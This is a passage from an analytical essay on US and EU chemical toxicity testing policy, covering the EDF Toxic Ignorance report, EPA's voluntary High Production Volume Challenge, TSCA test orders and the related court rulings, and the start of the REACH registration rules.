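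Wagner looked for statistical evidence in a sample of 43 chemicals from a federal list of chemicals whose releases companies must report. She used the number of patents that mentioned a chemical as a measure of how much companies were investing in it. That number had almost no correlation with the number of long-term animal studies on the chemical (0.09). The number of published court opinions about a chemical correlated very strongly with the number of studies of exposed people (0.94). Wagner sees this as evidence that research leads to lawsuits.

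The second result is weaker evidence than it looks. Lawsuits also lead to research, as happened with Bendectin, and a few heavily studied chemicals can produce a high correlation in a sample this small. In studies of people published since the mid-1980s, about 95 percent of authors worked at universities or research institutions, so companies probably did not do most of this work themselves. Long-term laboratory studies, which a manufacturer could run before selling anything, had no apparent correlation with litigation. Wagner calls this puzzling and acknowledges that there was no way to prove that liability rules cause manufacturers to avoid learning about hazards. Better evidence would come from a state that changed its rules on causation without changing its testing requirements. If companies there began to test more, liability would be the likely reason.

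The most useful evidence of whether a company prefers not to know is how it reacts to a warning. A warning makes a test more valuable to a company that wants to know whether its product is safe, so a company that had skipped testing only to save money should become more willing to test. Between 1975 and 1980, Johnson & Johnson received 150 of the more serious kind of complaint about its tampons. It checked leftover tampons against its manufacturing specifications when customers cooperated, but by the time of a later trial it had not studied whether tampons were related to vaginal infection. Once federal researchers looked into toxic shock syndrome, a sometimes fatal illness, their second study took three to four weeks to trace it to a bacterium that thrived with tampon use.

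Internal documents can show what a company knew about the gaps in its own data. A research director at Robins wrote that the company had inadequate animal data on the long-term safety of the Dalkon Shield. When the device had been on sale for nearly three years, the project coordinator wrote that it was about time to collect data on how the uterus affected it. These memos rule out simple oversight, and together with the hidden studies they make deliberate avoidance the most likely explanation. But such documents usually come to light only after many people have been hurt and have sued, so they provide little evidence about the thousands of untested chemicals that nobody has linked to an illness.

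## The 1997 Toxic Ignorance report and the voluntary testing programme

By the mid-1990s EPA could order tests but rarely did, and manufacturers had little reason to test without an order. EDF tried to change this through publicity. Its 1997 study, *Toxic Ignorance*, examined how much the public could find out about the most widely used chemicals. By October 1998 the industry's main trade association had agreed to a voluntary testing programme to fill the gaps in toxicity data.

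### Measuring the data gap

EDF set out to update a 1984 survey by the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences. The council's committees combined lists of pesticides, drugs, food additives, cosmetic ingredients and industrial chemicals into 65,725 entries and drew a random sample of 675. According to the National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions*, they then picked 100 substances that had at least minimal toxicity information and studied those in detail. The often-quoted figure that 78 percent of high-volume industrial chemicals lacked minimal toxicity information comes from the sample of 675.

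The committees used the 100 substances to assess the quality of existing tests. They compared each study with standard protocols, but according to the National Academies' *Data Evaluation* they would also accept studies that met basic scientific criteria, such as a clearly described dose and a comparable control group. They judged about 80 percent of the short-term tests good enough not to need repeating, but only a third to a half of the long-term ones.

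*Toxic Ignorance* (Roe, Pease and colleagues, 1997) examined 100 chemicals chosen at random from 486 that were both high production volume and already regulated under a major federal or California environmental law. It searched four public databases for the health tests in the OECD's screening set, leaving out the set's tests on wildlife and environmental fate. The health tests fall into six categories, and the report counted a category as filled if it had one public test, regardless of the test's quality. Of the 100 chemicals, 71 had at least one empty category.

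With a sample of this size, the true share among the 486 could be about eight percentage points higher or lower. Roe and colleagues applied the result to all roughly 3,000 high production volume chemicals. They argued that this probably understated the problem, because regulators seldom single out a chemical that nobody has tested. Their data support this argument, since 51 percent of the 47 sampled chemicals on a federal register of toxic releases lacked a full set of tests, which implies that about 89 percent of the other 53 also lacked one.

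*Toxic Ignorance* also concluded that there had been no significant improvement since 1984. This is harder to accept, because the two studies used different definitions of adequate data and sampled different groups of chemicals. The drop from 78 to 71 percent is therefore weak evidence about the trend.

In 1998 EPA looked at all high production volume chemicals. EPA's *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program* reports that 43 percent had no public data on any of six basic endpoints (the effects and properties that tests measure). Only 7 percent had data on all six.

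EPA's 43 percent and EDF's 71 percent measure different things. EPA's figure is the share of chemicals with no data at all, while EDF's is the share missing at least one kind of test, for which the equivalent EPA figure is 93 percent. More than 90 percent of EDF's sample had some test of acute toxicity, so very few of those chemicals would have counted as having no data. The 93 percent is higher than EDF's figure probably because EPA included chemicals that no environmental law had singled out and also looked for data on ecotoxicity and environmental fate.

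The Chemical Manufacturers Association did its own survey and concluded that 47 percent of the chemicals had a full set of data. Applegate and Baer note that others read the same survey as showing that 91 percent lacked a full set of public data, which is close to EPA's result.

The main objection to these figures was that companies had studies they had never published. EDF had asked Dow and DuPont to check its scores for 17 of their chemicals, and the companies agreed with 15. DuPont pointed out a public study that EDF's search had missed. Dow thought that its private studies of another chemical should count. Roe and colleagues replied that private data cannot assure the public that a chemical is safe. That is a fair answer about what the public knows, but a regulator also has to know how many new tests are needed. The programme that followed provided better evidence on that.

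### From a report to an agreement

In July 1997 Fred Krupp, executive director of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), wrote to the chief executives of the 100 largest American chemical manufacturers, asking them to complete basic health tests on their high-volume chemicals by January 2000. Eighty companies replied, and most agreed that more testing and disclosure were needed. In December EDF took out advertisements in *USA Today* naming eleven companies that had agreed to do the tests and six that had refused. More than 60 of the companies that replied had neither agreed to do the tests nor refused. The six that refused said that existing efforts were satisfactory, according to EDF's *Eleven Major Chemical Makers Agree to Health Tests; Some Refuse* (1997).

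In April 1998 the federal government launched the Chemical Right-to-Know Initiative, which EPA describes as an effort to get screening data on about 2,800 high-volume chemicals. Vice President Al Gore called on the industry to speed up its testing. On 9 October EPA, EDF, the Chemical Manufacturers Association and the American Petroleum Institute announced the High Production Volume Challenge, under which companies would supply the data by 2004.

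The Environmental Defense Fund's *Industry to Test 2,800 Major Chemicals for Health, Environmental Effects* reports an industry cost estimate of $500 million to $700 million, or about $180,000 to $250,000 per chemical. Companies had 13 months to volunteer their chemicals, after which EPA was to order tests on the rest. EDF said the testing would have taken about 50 years at the earlier pace.

The agreement benefited both sides. EPA did not have to make the findings that TSCA required for a test rule, which had taken it years to make for a handful of chemicals. Companies could set their own schedules, share costs and group similar chemicals to avoid some tests.

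### How the Challenge worked

A company, or a consortium of companies that made the same or similar chemicals, "sponsored" a chemical by writing to EPA and naming the year in which it would submit its plans. The sponsor and EPA then went through these steps:

1. The sponsor collected existing studies, published or not, and summarised each in enough detail for an outside expert to judge it.
2. It sent EPA the summaries with a test plan showing how it would fill each remaining gap.
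3. EPA posted both documents online for 120 days of public comment and asked the sponsor not to start any tests until the period ended.
4. The sponsor filled the gaps and submitted a final set of data, which EPA also made public.

Sponsors could instead use an international programme run by the industry and the OECD, in which governments reviewed a draft assessment of each chemical. That programme did not require a test plan or public comment.

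A sponsor could fill a gap without running a test by placing a chemical in a category with similar ones and estimating its results from tests on other members. This method is called read-across. Sponsors put about 80 percent of the chemicals into categories.

*High Hopes, Low Marks* (Denison 2007), EDF's report card on the programme, uses EPA statistics to show where sponsors proposed to get their data. Published studies would supply 20 to 25 percent of the required results, unpublished studies 30 to 35 percent, estimates 30 to 40 percent, and new tests less than 10 percent.

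Dow's argument had some merit. By 2004 sponsors had submitted more than 6,800 studies that were not publicly available when the programme began, 59 percent of all the existing studies they reported. EPA called this a major success. Because so many studies had been missing from the public record, an empty entry in a public database is poor evidence that a company chose not to learn about a chemical's toxicity. Wagner had thought widespread secret testing unlikely. Many of the newly submitted studies may have been routine tests with reassuring results, but there were far more of them than outsiders could have known.

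The American Chemistry Council, formerly the Chemical Manufacturers Association, went further. According to Denison, it claimed that there had never really been any "toxic ignorance" and that the Challenge had simply let companies show what they already knew. The statistics on the test plans do not support this, because even after searching their own files, sponsors had no adequate study of the chemical itself for 40 to 50 percent of the required results. Denison adds that the claim contradicts the industry's own estimates of testing costs, which assumed that no data existed.

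### The animal welfare objection

The founders of the Challenge planned it without consulting animal protection groups, which objected that it could kill millions of animals. Bishop, Manuppello and colleagues, who worked for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), give the fullest account of the objection in *Animal Use and Lessons Learned in the U.S. High Production Volume Chemicals* (2012). They calculate that running a separate test for every required result on the 1,420 chemicals sponsored directly through EPA would have used about 3.5 million animals.

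After protests, the White House and EPA agreed in 1999 to new guidance. EPA told sponsors to use existing data as fully as possible, group related chemicals, and avoid animal tests where a validated alternative was reasonably available. The programme used about 127,000 animals. Of the results that might have needed animal tests, read-across from related chemicals supplied 55 percent, existing data 27 percent and new animal tests 6.6 percent.

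Some of the tests that sponsors avoided would have made no sense. The manufacturer FMC pointed out that butyllithium reacts so strongly with air, moisture and animal tissue that laboratory staff would probably have to kill the animals before the study ended. EPA agreed not to ask for the tests.

Bishop and colleagues also argue that EDF and EPA had overstated the data gap by overlooking many databases. The existing studies partly support this argument. Read-across estimates support it less, because most did not exist before the Challenge and they were only as reliable as the chemical categories they were based on. EDF or EPA disputed the reasoning for nearly half of the categories they reviewed. Denison also worried that a company could accept an estimate when it was favourable and run a test only when it was not.

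EDF often asked for more testing on plans where PETA wanted less. By mid-2004 EDF had commented on 89 percent of the posted plans, and PETA and a doctors' group on 62 percent. All other outside groups and private individuals had commented on fewer than 3 percent.

### What the companies delivered

The original list contained 2,782 chemicals. EPA removed 425, mostly because companies no longer made them in such large amounts, and governments in the OECD took responsibility for another 193. Companies sponsored 1,899 of the remaining 2,164, or 88 percent. The other 265 had no sponsor and became known as orphans. EPA and the industry usually reported more than 2,200 sponsored chemicals, but that total included several hundred that were not on the original list.

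Sponsors were much slower to finish than to sign up. Denison counted what they had submitted by July 2007, two and a half years after the deadline:

| | Directly through EPA | Through the international programme | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals sponsored | 1,165 | 734 | 1,899 |
| First submission received | 1,134 (97%) | 381 (52%) | 1,515 (80%) |
| Final submission received | 629 (54%) | 330 (45%) | 959 (51%) |

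Publicity may explain part of the difference between the routes in first submissions. EPA posted the plans of companies that used the direct route, and EDF tracked who was late. EDF's *Report Shows Renewed Effort Needed For Landmark Chemical Assessment Program To Succeed* (2003), published under its name at the time, Environmental Defense, ranked companies by their overdue commitments. Aztec Peroxides ranked last, with all ten of its commitments more than a year late. But companies on the international route also had to wait for a government to review their work, so the delay was not entirely their fault. The difference was much smaller for final submissions.

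The quality of the submissions was also a problem. EDF or EPA said that 83 percent of the plans they reviewed needed, or might need, more testing or information. EDF's average grade for the plans fell from 3.4 out of 4 in 2001 to 1.8 in 2006. EDF had helped to design the programme and was openly critical of the industry, so its grades deserve some caution. But EPA also found gaps in at least two of the first five final data sets it assessed. EPA also had a backlog of 31 plans that were still awaiting its comments after the 120 days had passed.

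Because the programme was voluntary, sponsors could ignore EPA's advice. Bishop and colleagues found that the agency recommended 154 tests beyond those sponsors had proposed. Sponsors agreed to 75 and declined 79. They also went ahead with 12 of the 49 animal tests EPA had told them were unnecessary.

The industry stressed participation and openness. In a conference talk reported in EHS Today's *AIHce*, Steven Russell, counsel for the American Chemistry Council, said the programme had led companies to pay more attention to product safety and make more research public. EPA wrote in 2004 that participation had exceeded all expectations. These limited claims are reasonable. But Denison reports that the council also said the Challenge was finished and had provided complete data on more than 2,200 chemicals, when sponsors had made final submissions for only about half of the original chemicals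 they had taken on.

The data were still useful. By December 2006 EPA had run an automated screen on 755 chemicals and put 213 of them in the group most in need of further study. It could not classify another 272, partly because their data were incomplete or ambiguous.

### The orphans and the threat of test rules

EPA had warned that it would require tests on any chemical without a sponsor. In December 2000 it proposed a test rule for 37 of them. The final rule, issued in March 2006, covered only 17, and EPA later dropped one of those. The agency relied on the finding about volume and exposure, but it still had to make the other findings the act required, prepare an economic analysis and get White House approval.

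EPA also had to answer objections from PETA, which wanted to see companies' test plans in advance so it could look for existing data. EPA replied that it had already searched for such data, with help from the industry's 1998 survey, and had proposed only the tests each chemical needed.

By mid-2007, EPA had required tests on only 6 percent of the orphan chemicals. In 2006 it had ordered companies to submit unpublished studies and exposure data on many of the others, hoping these would provide enough evidence for further rules. In February 2010, more than eleven years after the Challenge began, EPA's *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals* (2010) was still only a proposal to require tests on a third group. The number of orphans fell from about 500 in early 2003 to 265 in 2007, partly because some found late sponsors.

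The threat of test rules probably still mattered at the start, when companies couldn't know how slowly EPA would act. EDF's letters had won commitments from eleven companies in four months. More than 400 signed up once the government and trade associations were involved and test rules were the stated alternative. These companies also had more time and could share costs, so the threat does not explain all of the increase.

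Companies seem to have volunteered less once the pressure eased. By 2002 hundreds more chemicals had passed the million-pound threshold, and in 2005 the industry announced its own follow-up scheme to cover 574 of them. Companies sponsored 40 percent, less than half the rate in the original Challenge. EPA had expected testing of new high-volume chemicals to become routine, but when it checked 235 that had crossed the threshold by 1998, it found no public data on 49 percent and a full set for only 2 percent, slightly worse than its results for the original list.

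Publicity and the threat of regulation therefore persuaded most companies to make a public promise and release the data they already had, at far less cost to EPA than hundreds of test rules. They were much less effective at getting companies to finish the work or run tests they did not want to do. EPA needed a legal power it could use quickly to compel those companies, and it did not have one in 2007.

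## The 2016 amendments and testing by order

In June 2016 Congress amended TSCA with the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. The act let EPA issue test orders, which require named companies to test a chemical. EPA had lacked a quick legal power of this kind during the Challenge. The act also changed how EPA reviews existing and new chemicals. Over the next ten years, EPA ordered tests on 15 chemicals.

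### Deadlines, costs and new chemicals

The original act let EPA leave an existing chemical alone indefinitely. Now EPA has to designate chemicals as high or low priority and evaluate the risk of each high-priority one within three years, with one possible six-month extension. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it has a year to propose restrictions and two years to make them final. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) lists many missed deadlines. For example, EPA finished evaluating the solvent 1-bromopropane in August 2020, so it should have issued final restrictions by August 2022, but it still had not done so in June 2026.

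The amendments also barred EPA from considering cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, so a company can't defeat that finding by showing that a ban would be expensive. EPA still considers cost when it chooses restrictions, but it no longer has to pick the least burdensome measure, a requirement the asbestos ban had failed to meet. EPA must still support a finding of unreasonable risk with evidence, so missing data can still keep a chemical from being restricted.

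A company now has to wait for EPA's decision before it makes a new chemical, even if EPA misses its 90-day deadline. The Fifth Circuit (2024) explained that EPA can find that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, that it is not likely to, or that there is too little information to tell. In that last case, EPA must restrict the chemical enough to protect against an unreasonable risk. It may cap the volume, require protective equipment or forbid production until the company has run certain tests.

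This is close to a market access condition, which bars anyone from making or selling a product until they have submitted required evidence. But the company needs a decision from EPA, not a particular set of test results. EPA can still use predictions to clear a chemical submitted without toxicity tests. Even when EPA finds the information insufficient, the company may be able to start production by accepting restrictions, without filling the data gap.

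The restrictions do give companies some reason to test, since good results might help them avoid restrictions. Prero, Culleen and colleagues found in *Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report* that 84 percent of EPA's decisions on new chemicals in the 2025 fiscal year led to some form of regulation. In the first half of 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond, EPA found only 11 chemicals not likely to present an unreasonable risk.

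But a company that pays for tests may still wait years for a decision. EPA had 571 submissions pending in June 2026, and its reviews have taken multiple years on average. Prero and colleagues see a promising sign in 18 notices that EPA both received and decided in the 2025 fiscal year, after an average wait of less than six months. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because counting only notices decided in the year they arrived excludes any that waited more than 12 months.

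Existing chemicals face no such condition and stay on sale while EPA evaluates them. EPA can order tests to help it set priorities, but Congress barred it from using that power to require a minimum set of data for chemicals in general. EPA therefore cannot use these orders to create a compulsory version of SIDS.

### How a test order works

EPA can now issue an order instead of a test rule under section 4(a)(1), but it still has to make the original findings about risk or about volume and exposure. Congress added a separate power in section 4(a)(2) that requires neither finding. EPA only has to determine that it needs the information for one of the purposes in the act. According to EPA's *TSCA Section 4 Test Orders*, these purposes include reviewing a new chemical, evaluating the risk of a high-priority one, setting priorities, and meeting another federal agency's testing needs.

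Judge Henderson (2024), in *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, set out the steps EPA has to follow under section 4(a)(2):

1. Determine that the new information is necessary. For a risk evaluation, this depends on what the evaluation has to cover. If EPA has to assess the risk to birds and has no long-term data on birds, it can conclude that it needs some.
2. Write a statement of need. EPA has to identify the missing information, describe how it used the information reasonably available to it, justify any test on vertebrate animals, and explain why it chose an order over a rule or a negotiated agreement.
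3. Start with screening and move up to advanced tests, unless existing information justifies going straight to the advanced ones.
4. Before ordering a test on vertebrates, consider existing toxicity data and alternatives such as computer models and automated laboratory screening.
5. Specify the chemical, the test protocols and the deadline, after considering the relative costs of the protocols and whether laboratories will have the space and staff.

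EPA can issue an order without first giving the companies notice or taking public comments. The companies can then agree to run the tests or, within 30 days, send EPA existing studies that they think it has not considered. They can also ask for more time. If the studies are good enough, EPA cancels the part of the order they cover. A company that ignores an order violates TSCA, as EPA warned 3M and Wacker Chemical in its *Order under Section 4 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*.

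Allowing companies to submit existing studies instead of testing helps with the problem of unpublished studies, which the Challenge had exposed. EPA can order a test without knowing whether a company has already done it, and a company that has can hand over the results rather than repeat the work. EPA's *List of Chemicals Subject to Section 4 Test Orders* shows that the agency accepted existing information in place of one test on triphenyl phosphate and two on another chemical used in flame retardants.

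### Orders on 15 chemicals

EPA issued its first test order in March 2020, almost four years after the amendments. It covered Pigment Violet 29, a colouring used in car paint and plastics, and required solubility tests and measurements of workers' exposure to dust. In January 2021 EPA ordered tests on nine more chemicals, seven chlorinated compounds and two ingredients of flame retardants. These orders mostly concerned aquatic life and workers' exposure. In March 2022 EPA ordered further tests on eight of the nine.

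EPA needed the results for risk evaluations due no later than June 2023. It designated these chemicals as high priority in December 2019 but took more than a year to issue the first orders, and it sent the second group only 15 months before the deadline. At the end of June 2026, seven of the nine evaluations were still unfinished. The testing can't explain all the delay, because EPA was also late with evaluations and rules for many other chemicals. But the power to order tests quickly is of limited use if EPA takes a year or two to decide which tests it wants.

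The other five orders concerned PFAS, a large family of fluorine compounds often called "forever chemicals" because they break down very slowly. In October 2021 EPA published a national strategy for testing them. The agency sorted PFAS into categories by structure, physical properties and existing toxicity data, then named 24 chemicals to represent categories that lacked data. The strategy used the same reasoning as read-across in the Challenge, except that EPA chose the categories and the chemicals to test.

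The PFAS orders rest on section 4(a)(1), so EPA has to make the older findings. Testing proceeds in tiers. The third order gave companies 446 days to submit first-tier results, after which EPA would decide which further tests it needed, according to National Law Review's *EPA Issues Third TSCA Test Order for PFAS*. In the fifth order, EPA (2024) required Chemours, DuPont and three other companies to test 6:2 fluorotelomer acrylate, which manufacturers use to make plastics, textiles and leather goods. The early tests in that order include the Ames test, which Congress had left out of the 1976 act.

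EPA issued these five orders between June 2022 and October 2024. Two of them covered chemicals that were not among the 24 candidates, possibly because EPA had found better representatives of their groups. That left 21 candidates without an order. At about two orders a year, EPA would need roughly another ten years to reach them all.

EPA has not kept up even that rate. It had projected about 14 test orders a year for 2024 to 2026, about ten of them for PFAS, but Prero and colleagues found that it issued none in 2025. Beveridge & Diamond reported in mid-2026 that EPA had issued none since October 2024. The firm expected none until EPA received companies' unpublished studies on the five chemicals it designated as high priority in December 2024. EPA has repeatedly postponed the deadline for those studies, most recently to May 2027.

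Waiting for existing studies can save money and spare animals, but it also means that EPA uses test orders less than it used test rules, the slow method that orders were meant to improve on. By 2005, its rules had covered 185 chemicals in 29 years, or about six a year. Its orders covered 15 in the ten years after the amendments, or 1.5 a year. The comparison is rough, since some rules covered many chemicals at once and orders often required several kinds of study. Still, it suggests that the rulemaking procedure was not the only obstacle to testing. EPA itself describes developing an order as "complex and resource-intensive".

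Outside groups have little power to speed EPA up. In October 2020, several petitioned the agency to make Chemours pay for tests on 54 PFAS. EPA said it had granted the petition, but the groups challenged its response in court. A federal appeals court agreed that EPA had granted the petition and held that courts cannot review such a decision, according to JD Supra's *Appellate Court Affirms Decision That TSCA Section 21 Petition Seeking PFAS Testing*.

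### The quail test

The first major court decision on test orders concerned 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a liquid used to make other chemicals. In March 2022 EPA ordered seven companies to test whether long-term exposure affects reproduction in earthworms and birds. For the bird test, a laboratory would feed the chemical continuously to northern bobwhite quail. The companies agreed to do both tests, but the Vinyl Institute, a trade group that managed their consortium, challenged the bird test in the federal appeals court in Washington. The American Chemistry Council, PETA and a doctors' group that opposes animal testing supported the challenge.

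EPA estimated that the bird test would cost $288,283, or about $41,000 each if the seven companies split it equally. The lawsuit took more than two years, so the companies may have cared more about the test's results or the precedent for later orders than about its price.

In July 2024 the court cancelled the order. Henderson held that EPA needed "substantial evidence in the record taken as a whole", and that this standard was as demanding for orders as the court had found it for test rules in 1988. The record included the order and the public documents EPA had relied on, such as its 119-page plan for the risk evaluation. The court excluded spreadsheets and other files that EPA had shown the Vinyl Institute only after the lawsuit began, because an agency has to defend its decision on the grounds it gave at the time.

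Excluding those files decided most of the case. The court considered six matters, and EPA lost on four:

| What the parties disputed | Result | The court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether EPA had shown how existing data led it to require a new test | EPA lost | EPA discussed one study of chicken eggs, but did not identify a short-term bird study of a related chemical or explain why long-term results from mammals were no substitute |
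| Whether EPA had justified a test on vertebrates | EPA lost | The order said that no alternative was suitable but did not say which ones EPA had considered or why they would not work |
| Whether EPA had screened the chemical first | EPA lost | Reviewing existing information can count as screening, but EPA had not explained its review well enough |
| Whether EPA could choose an order over a rule or agreement | EPA won | An order was faster, and EPA was behind schedule |
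| Whether EPA had to show that birds were exposed at potentially toxic levels | EPA won | Section 4(a)(2) does not require this |
| Whether EPA had considered cost and laboratory capacity | EPA lost | EPA had not published its cost estimate, and even its private files did not mention laboratory capacity |

Judge Walker agreed that EPA should lose the case but did not join the passages on the choice of an order and on exposure.

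EPA had good answers to several of the court's questions. Its private files showed that it had considered three computer tools as alternatives to the bird test. EPA explained in its brief that one had found no similar chemicals, another predicted effects only on aquatic life, and the third dealt with cancer in humans. An EPA official also told the court that toxicologists do not use mammal data to predict effects on birds because birds and mammals differ too much. The court did not count any of this because EPA had not said it publicly when it issued the order.

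The court was strict with the industry too. It refused to let the Vinyl Institute add a consultant's report to the record because the companies could have sent it to EPA when they received the order. The Institute argued that it couldn't have known which information EPA had already considered. Henderson answered that the order and the evaluation plan had given it enough information to respond. The ruling makes it risky for a company to save its scientific objections for a lawsuit.

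### Whether the catch-22 has returned

Section 4(a)(2) removed the original catch-22, in which EPA needed evidence about a chemical before it could require tests. The court confirmed that the "more-than-theoretical" standard from the 2-ethylhexanoic acid case does not apply to section 4(a)(2). EPA now mainly has to show that it needs data it does not have. That should be easier when nobody has studied a chemical, because EPA has fewer studies to discuss.

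The court added a duty to explain publicly why each source of existing information falls short. EPA can meet most of this duty by publishing the analysis it already does. It would have to do more work on laboratory capacity, but it could answer that question. The ruling did not stop test orders, since EPA ordered tests on 6:2 fluorotelomer acrylate three months later. EPA issued no more orders after that, but a new administration took office in January 2025, and it is hard to separate the effect of the ruling from the effect of new priorities and limited staff.

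The catch-22 is stronger at an earlier stage, when EPA chooses which chemicals to evaluate. EPA has used section 4(a)(2) only for chemicals already under evaluation, and once it designates a chemical as high priority, it has three years, or three and a half at most, to finish evaluating it. A chemical with almost no data might need two rounds of tests in that time, and the first tier of a PFAS order alone can take 446 days. The deadline gives EPA a reason to pick chemicals that scientists have already studied. The five it designated in December 2024 included vinyl chloride, and the next five it began to consider included benzene, both long known to cause cancer in people. These may be sensible priorities, but evaluating these chemicals does little to fill the gaps for the thousands that lack basic tests.

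Companies that receive the orders say that EPA's difficulty is poor planning more than an excessive burden of proof. B&C Consortia Management, an affiliate of the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, organises groups of companies to carry out required tests. In comments to EPA described in Bergeson & Campbell's *B&C® Consortia Management Comments Quoted in Inside EPA Article* (2026), it said that EPA had underestimated the work of responding to an order and that the other seven orders from 2022 had flaws similar to those in the quail case. It gave several examples:

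- All nine orders from January 2021 required companies to measure workers' skin exposure by wiping their hands, but nobody had validated EPA's protocol for that purpose. Some of the equipment did not work with the chemicals or was not on the market.
- EPA ordered two studies of midges, small flies whose larvae live in sediment, using water containing trans-1,2-dichloroethylene. The consortium doubted that the chemical's properties would allow such a test. EPA let it run a trial, which confirmed the problem.
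- EPA wanted to know how much of the same chemical escaped from a foam adhesive or sealant, although the manufacturer was already removing it from the product. The companies tested some of the last products available.

The consortium manager has an interest in making orders look unreasonable, but these complaints are specific. EPA's agreement to a trial in the midge case suggests that it took at least that complaint seriously. Better planning would resolve most of the complaints. If EPA checked its protocols with laboratories before issuing an order, it would also gather the evidence on cost and capacity that the court found missing. The adhesive example is less convincing, because products sold earlier may keep releasing the chemical in people's homes.

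In December 2024 the Fluorotelomer Consortium (2024) asked the appeals court in Washington to review the order on 6:2 fluorotelomer acrylate. In July 2026 the trade publication *Inside EPA* reported that a court had stayed the first known test order case since the Vinyl Institute ruling. This is very probably the same case, since EPA has issued no later order. It could show how the court applies its new rules on public evidence to an order under section 4(a)(1), where EPA also has to make the older findings.

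### East Fork and the need for exposure data

The courts have also raised the standard of evidence for restricting a chemical, which affects EPA's need for new data. On 15 September 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit cancelled EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a widely used solvent. It also cancelled the finding of unreasonable risk on which the rule depended and sent both back to the agency (Bergeson, Engler and colleagues, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*). The court rejected a separate challenge by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that wanted stricter regulation.

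The rule had banned 40 of 53 uses of the solvent and allowed the other 13 under strict controls. It limited workers' exposure in those 13 uses to an eight-hour average of 2 parts per million in air, compared with 25 under existing workplace safety rules. According to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026), the court objected that EPA had made one finding for the whole chemical instead of judging each use separately, had assumed without enough evidence that workers wear no protective equipment, and had not shown that its restrictions went only as far as necessary to remove the unreasonable risk.

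EPA had already told the court in May 2025 that it was reconsidering two of its legal positions and would not defend them at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025). Judging each use separately may not spare many uses of methylene chloride from restrictions, because EPA did that in its 2020 evaluation and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of the 53 uses.

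The ruling on protective equipment may matter more for chemicals with less data. Companies know better than EPA whether their workers wear gloves and respirators, and how much of a chemical is in the air. If EPA can't assume the worst when it lacks this information, companies again benefit from not collecting it. EPA can order workplace measurements, as it did for the nine chemicals in January 2021, but it then has to get the protocols right and justify the order in public. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) also concludes that EPA needs a robust justification for setting aside information in the record, which gives companies with reassuring data a stronger reason to submit it.

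Strict court review can also work against companies. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sent back EPA's rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because EPA lacked substantial evidence for leaving some sources of exposure unregulated. Congress had specifically required EPA to restrict persistent toxic chemicals of this kind, and the court held that low exposure did not excuse EPA's failure to act. When the law starts with a duty to restrict a chemical, a lack of evidence can count against leaving it unregulated.

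### Fees and the next Congress

EPA pays for part of its work under TSCA with fees from chemical companies, and its power to charge those fees was due to expire on 30 September 2026. House and Senate committees used the renewal to propose wider changes. *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes a House draft from January that would revise many parts of the act and a Senate draft from February that focuses on new chemicals. The Senate draft would leave the evaluation of existing chemicals largely unchanged, so it would do little to change how EPA chooses which of them to study. By the end of June nobody had formally introduced either draft.

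Congress then put off the larger changes as the midterm elections approached. A temporary spending law signed on 2 September extended the fees only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). In November the Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027. Aidala and Hansen (2026), in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees, because they raise revenue, but probably would not change the act's substance. The new majority could try to strengthen EPA's testing powers, but it would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Without more money and staff, EPA would probably still issue few orders, since it has made little use of the powers it already has.

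## The EU rule of no data, no market

An American company must test an existing chemical only if EPA requires it to, and EPA has seldom done so. In 2006 the European Union instead put the duty on companies by adopting REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals). To keep making or selling a chemical under REACH, a company must submit a file of safety data, called a registration dossier, to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki.

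### What Article 5 requires

Article 5 of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) is headed "No data, no market". It says that substances that need registration "shall not be manufactured in the Community or placed on the market" until they are registered. Any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of such a substance a year must register it. Because Article 5 covers manufacture as well as sale, a company cannot make an unregistered chemical purely for export or for use in its own plant. A ban on sale alone would not have protected the workers who make the chemical or the people who live near the factory.

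REACH changed the default for existing chemicals. Under TSCA, an existing chemical stays on sale until EPA makes its findings and defends them, but REACH requires an unregistered chemical to leave the market once its deadline passes, even if companies have sold it for decades. ECHA doesn't have to show that the chemical may be dangerous or that people are exposed to it, which avoids the catch-22.

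To register a chemical, a company has to submit data and explain how to use it safely, but production can start without ECHA deciding whether the chemical is safe. American law on new chemicals has been stricter on this point since 2016.

The European Union exempts several groups of substances from registration. Medicines and food additives are exempt because other laws cover them. Annex IV of the regulation exempts substances of minimal risk, such as sucrose. Polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics, are also exempt, although a company may have to register the smaller molecules it builds them from. A company that uses a substance for research and development can notify ECHA, start work two weeks later, and go five years without registering it.

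A company can submit a much shorter dossier for an intermediate, a chemical that factories convert into other chemicals, if it keeps the intermediate rigorously contained. It provides the information it already has and usually runs no new tests. If it cannot meet the containment conditions, it must submit the full dossier.

### Tonnage bands and deadlines

The data a company must submit on a chemical depend on how many tonnes of it the company makes or imports each year. The requirements for each tonnage band include those for all lower bands.

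| Tonnes a year, per company | Main data added | Last deadline for existing chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical properties; skin and eye irritation; skin allergy; Ames test; single-dose toxicity; water fleas and algae; breakdown by microbes | 2018 |
| 10 to 100 | Gene and chromosome damage in mammalian cells; 28-day animal study; screening test for effects on reproduction; fish; chemical safety report | 2018 |
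| 100 to 1,000 | 90-day animal study; study of developing young; long-term tests on water fleas and fish; build-up in living things | 2013 |
| 1,000 or more | Full reproductive study; developing young of a second species; further long-term environmental tests | 2010 |

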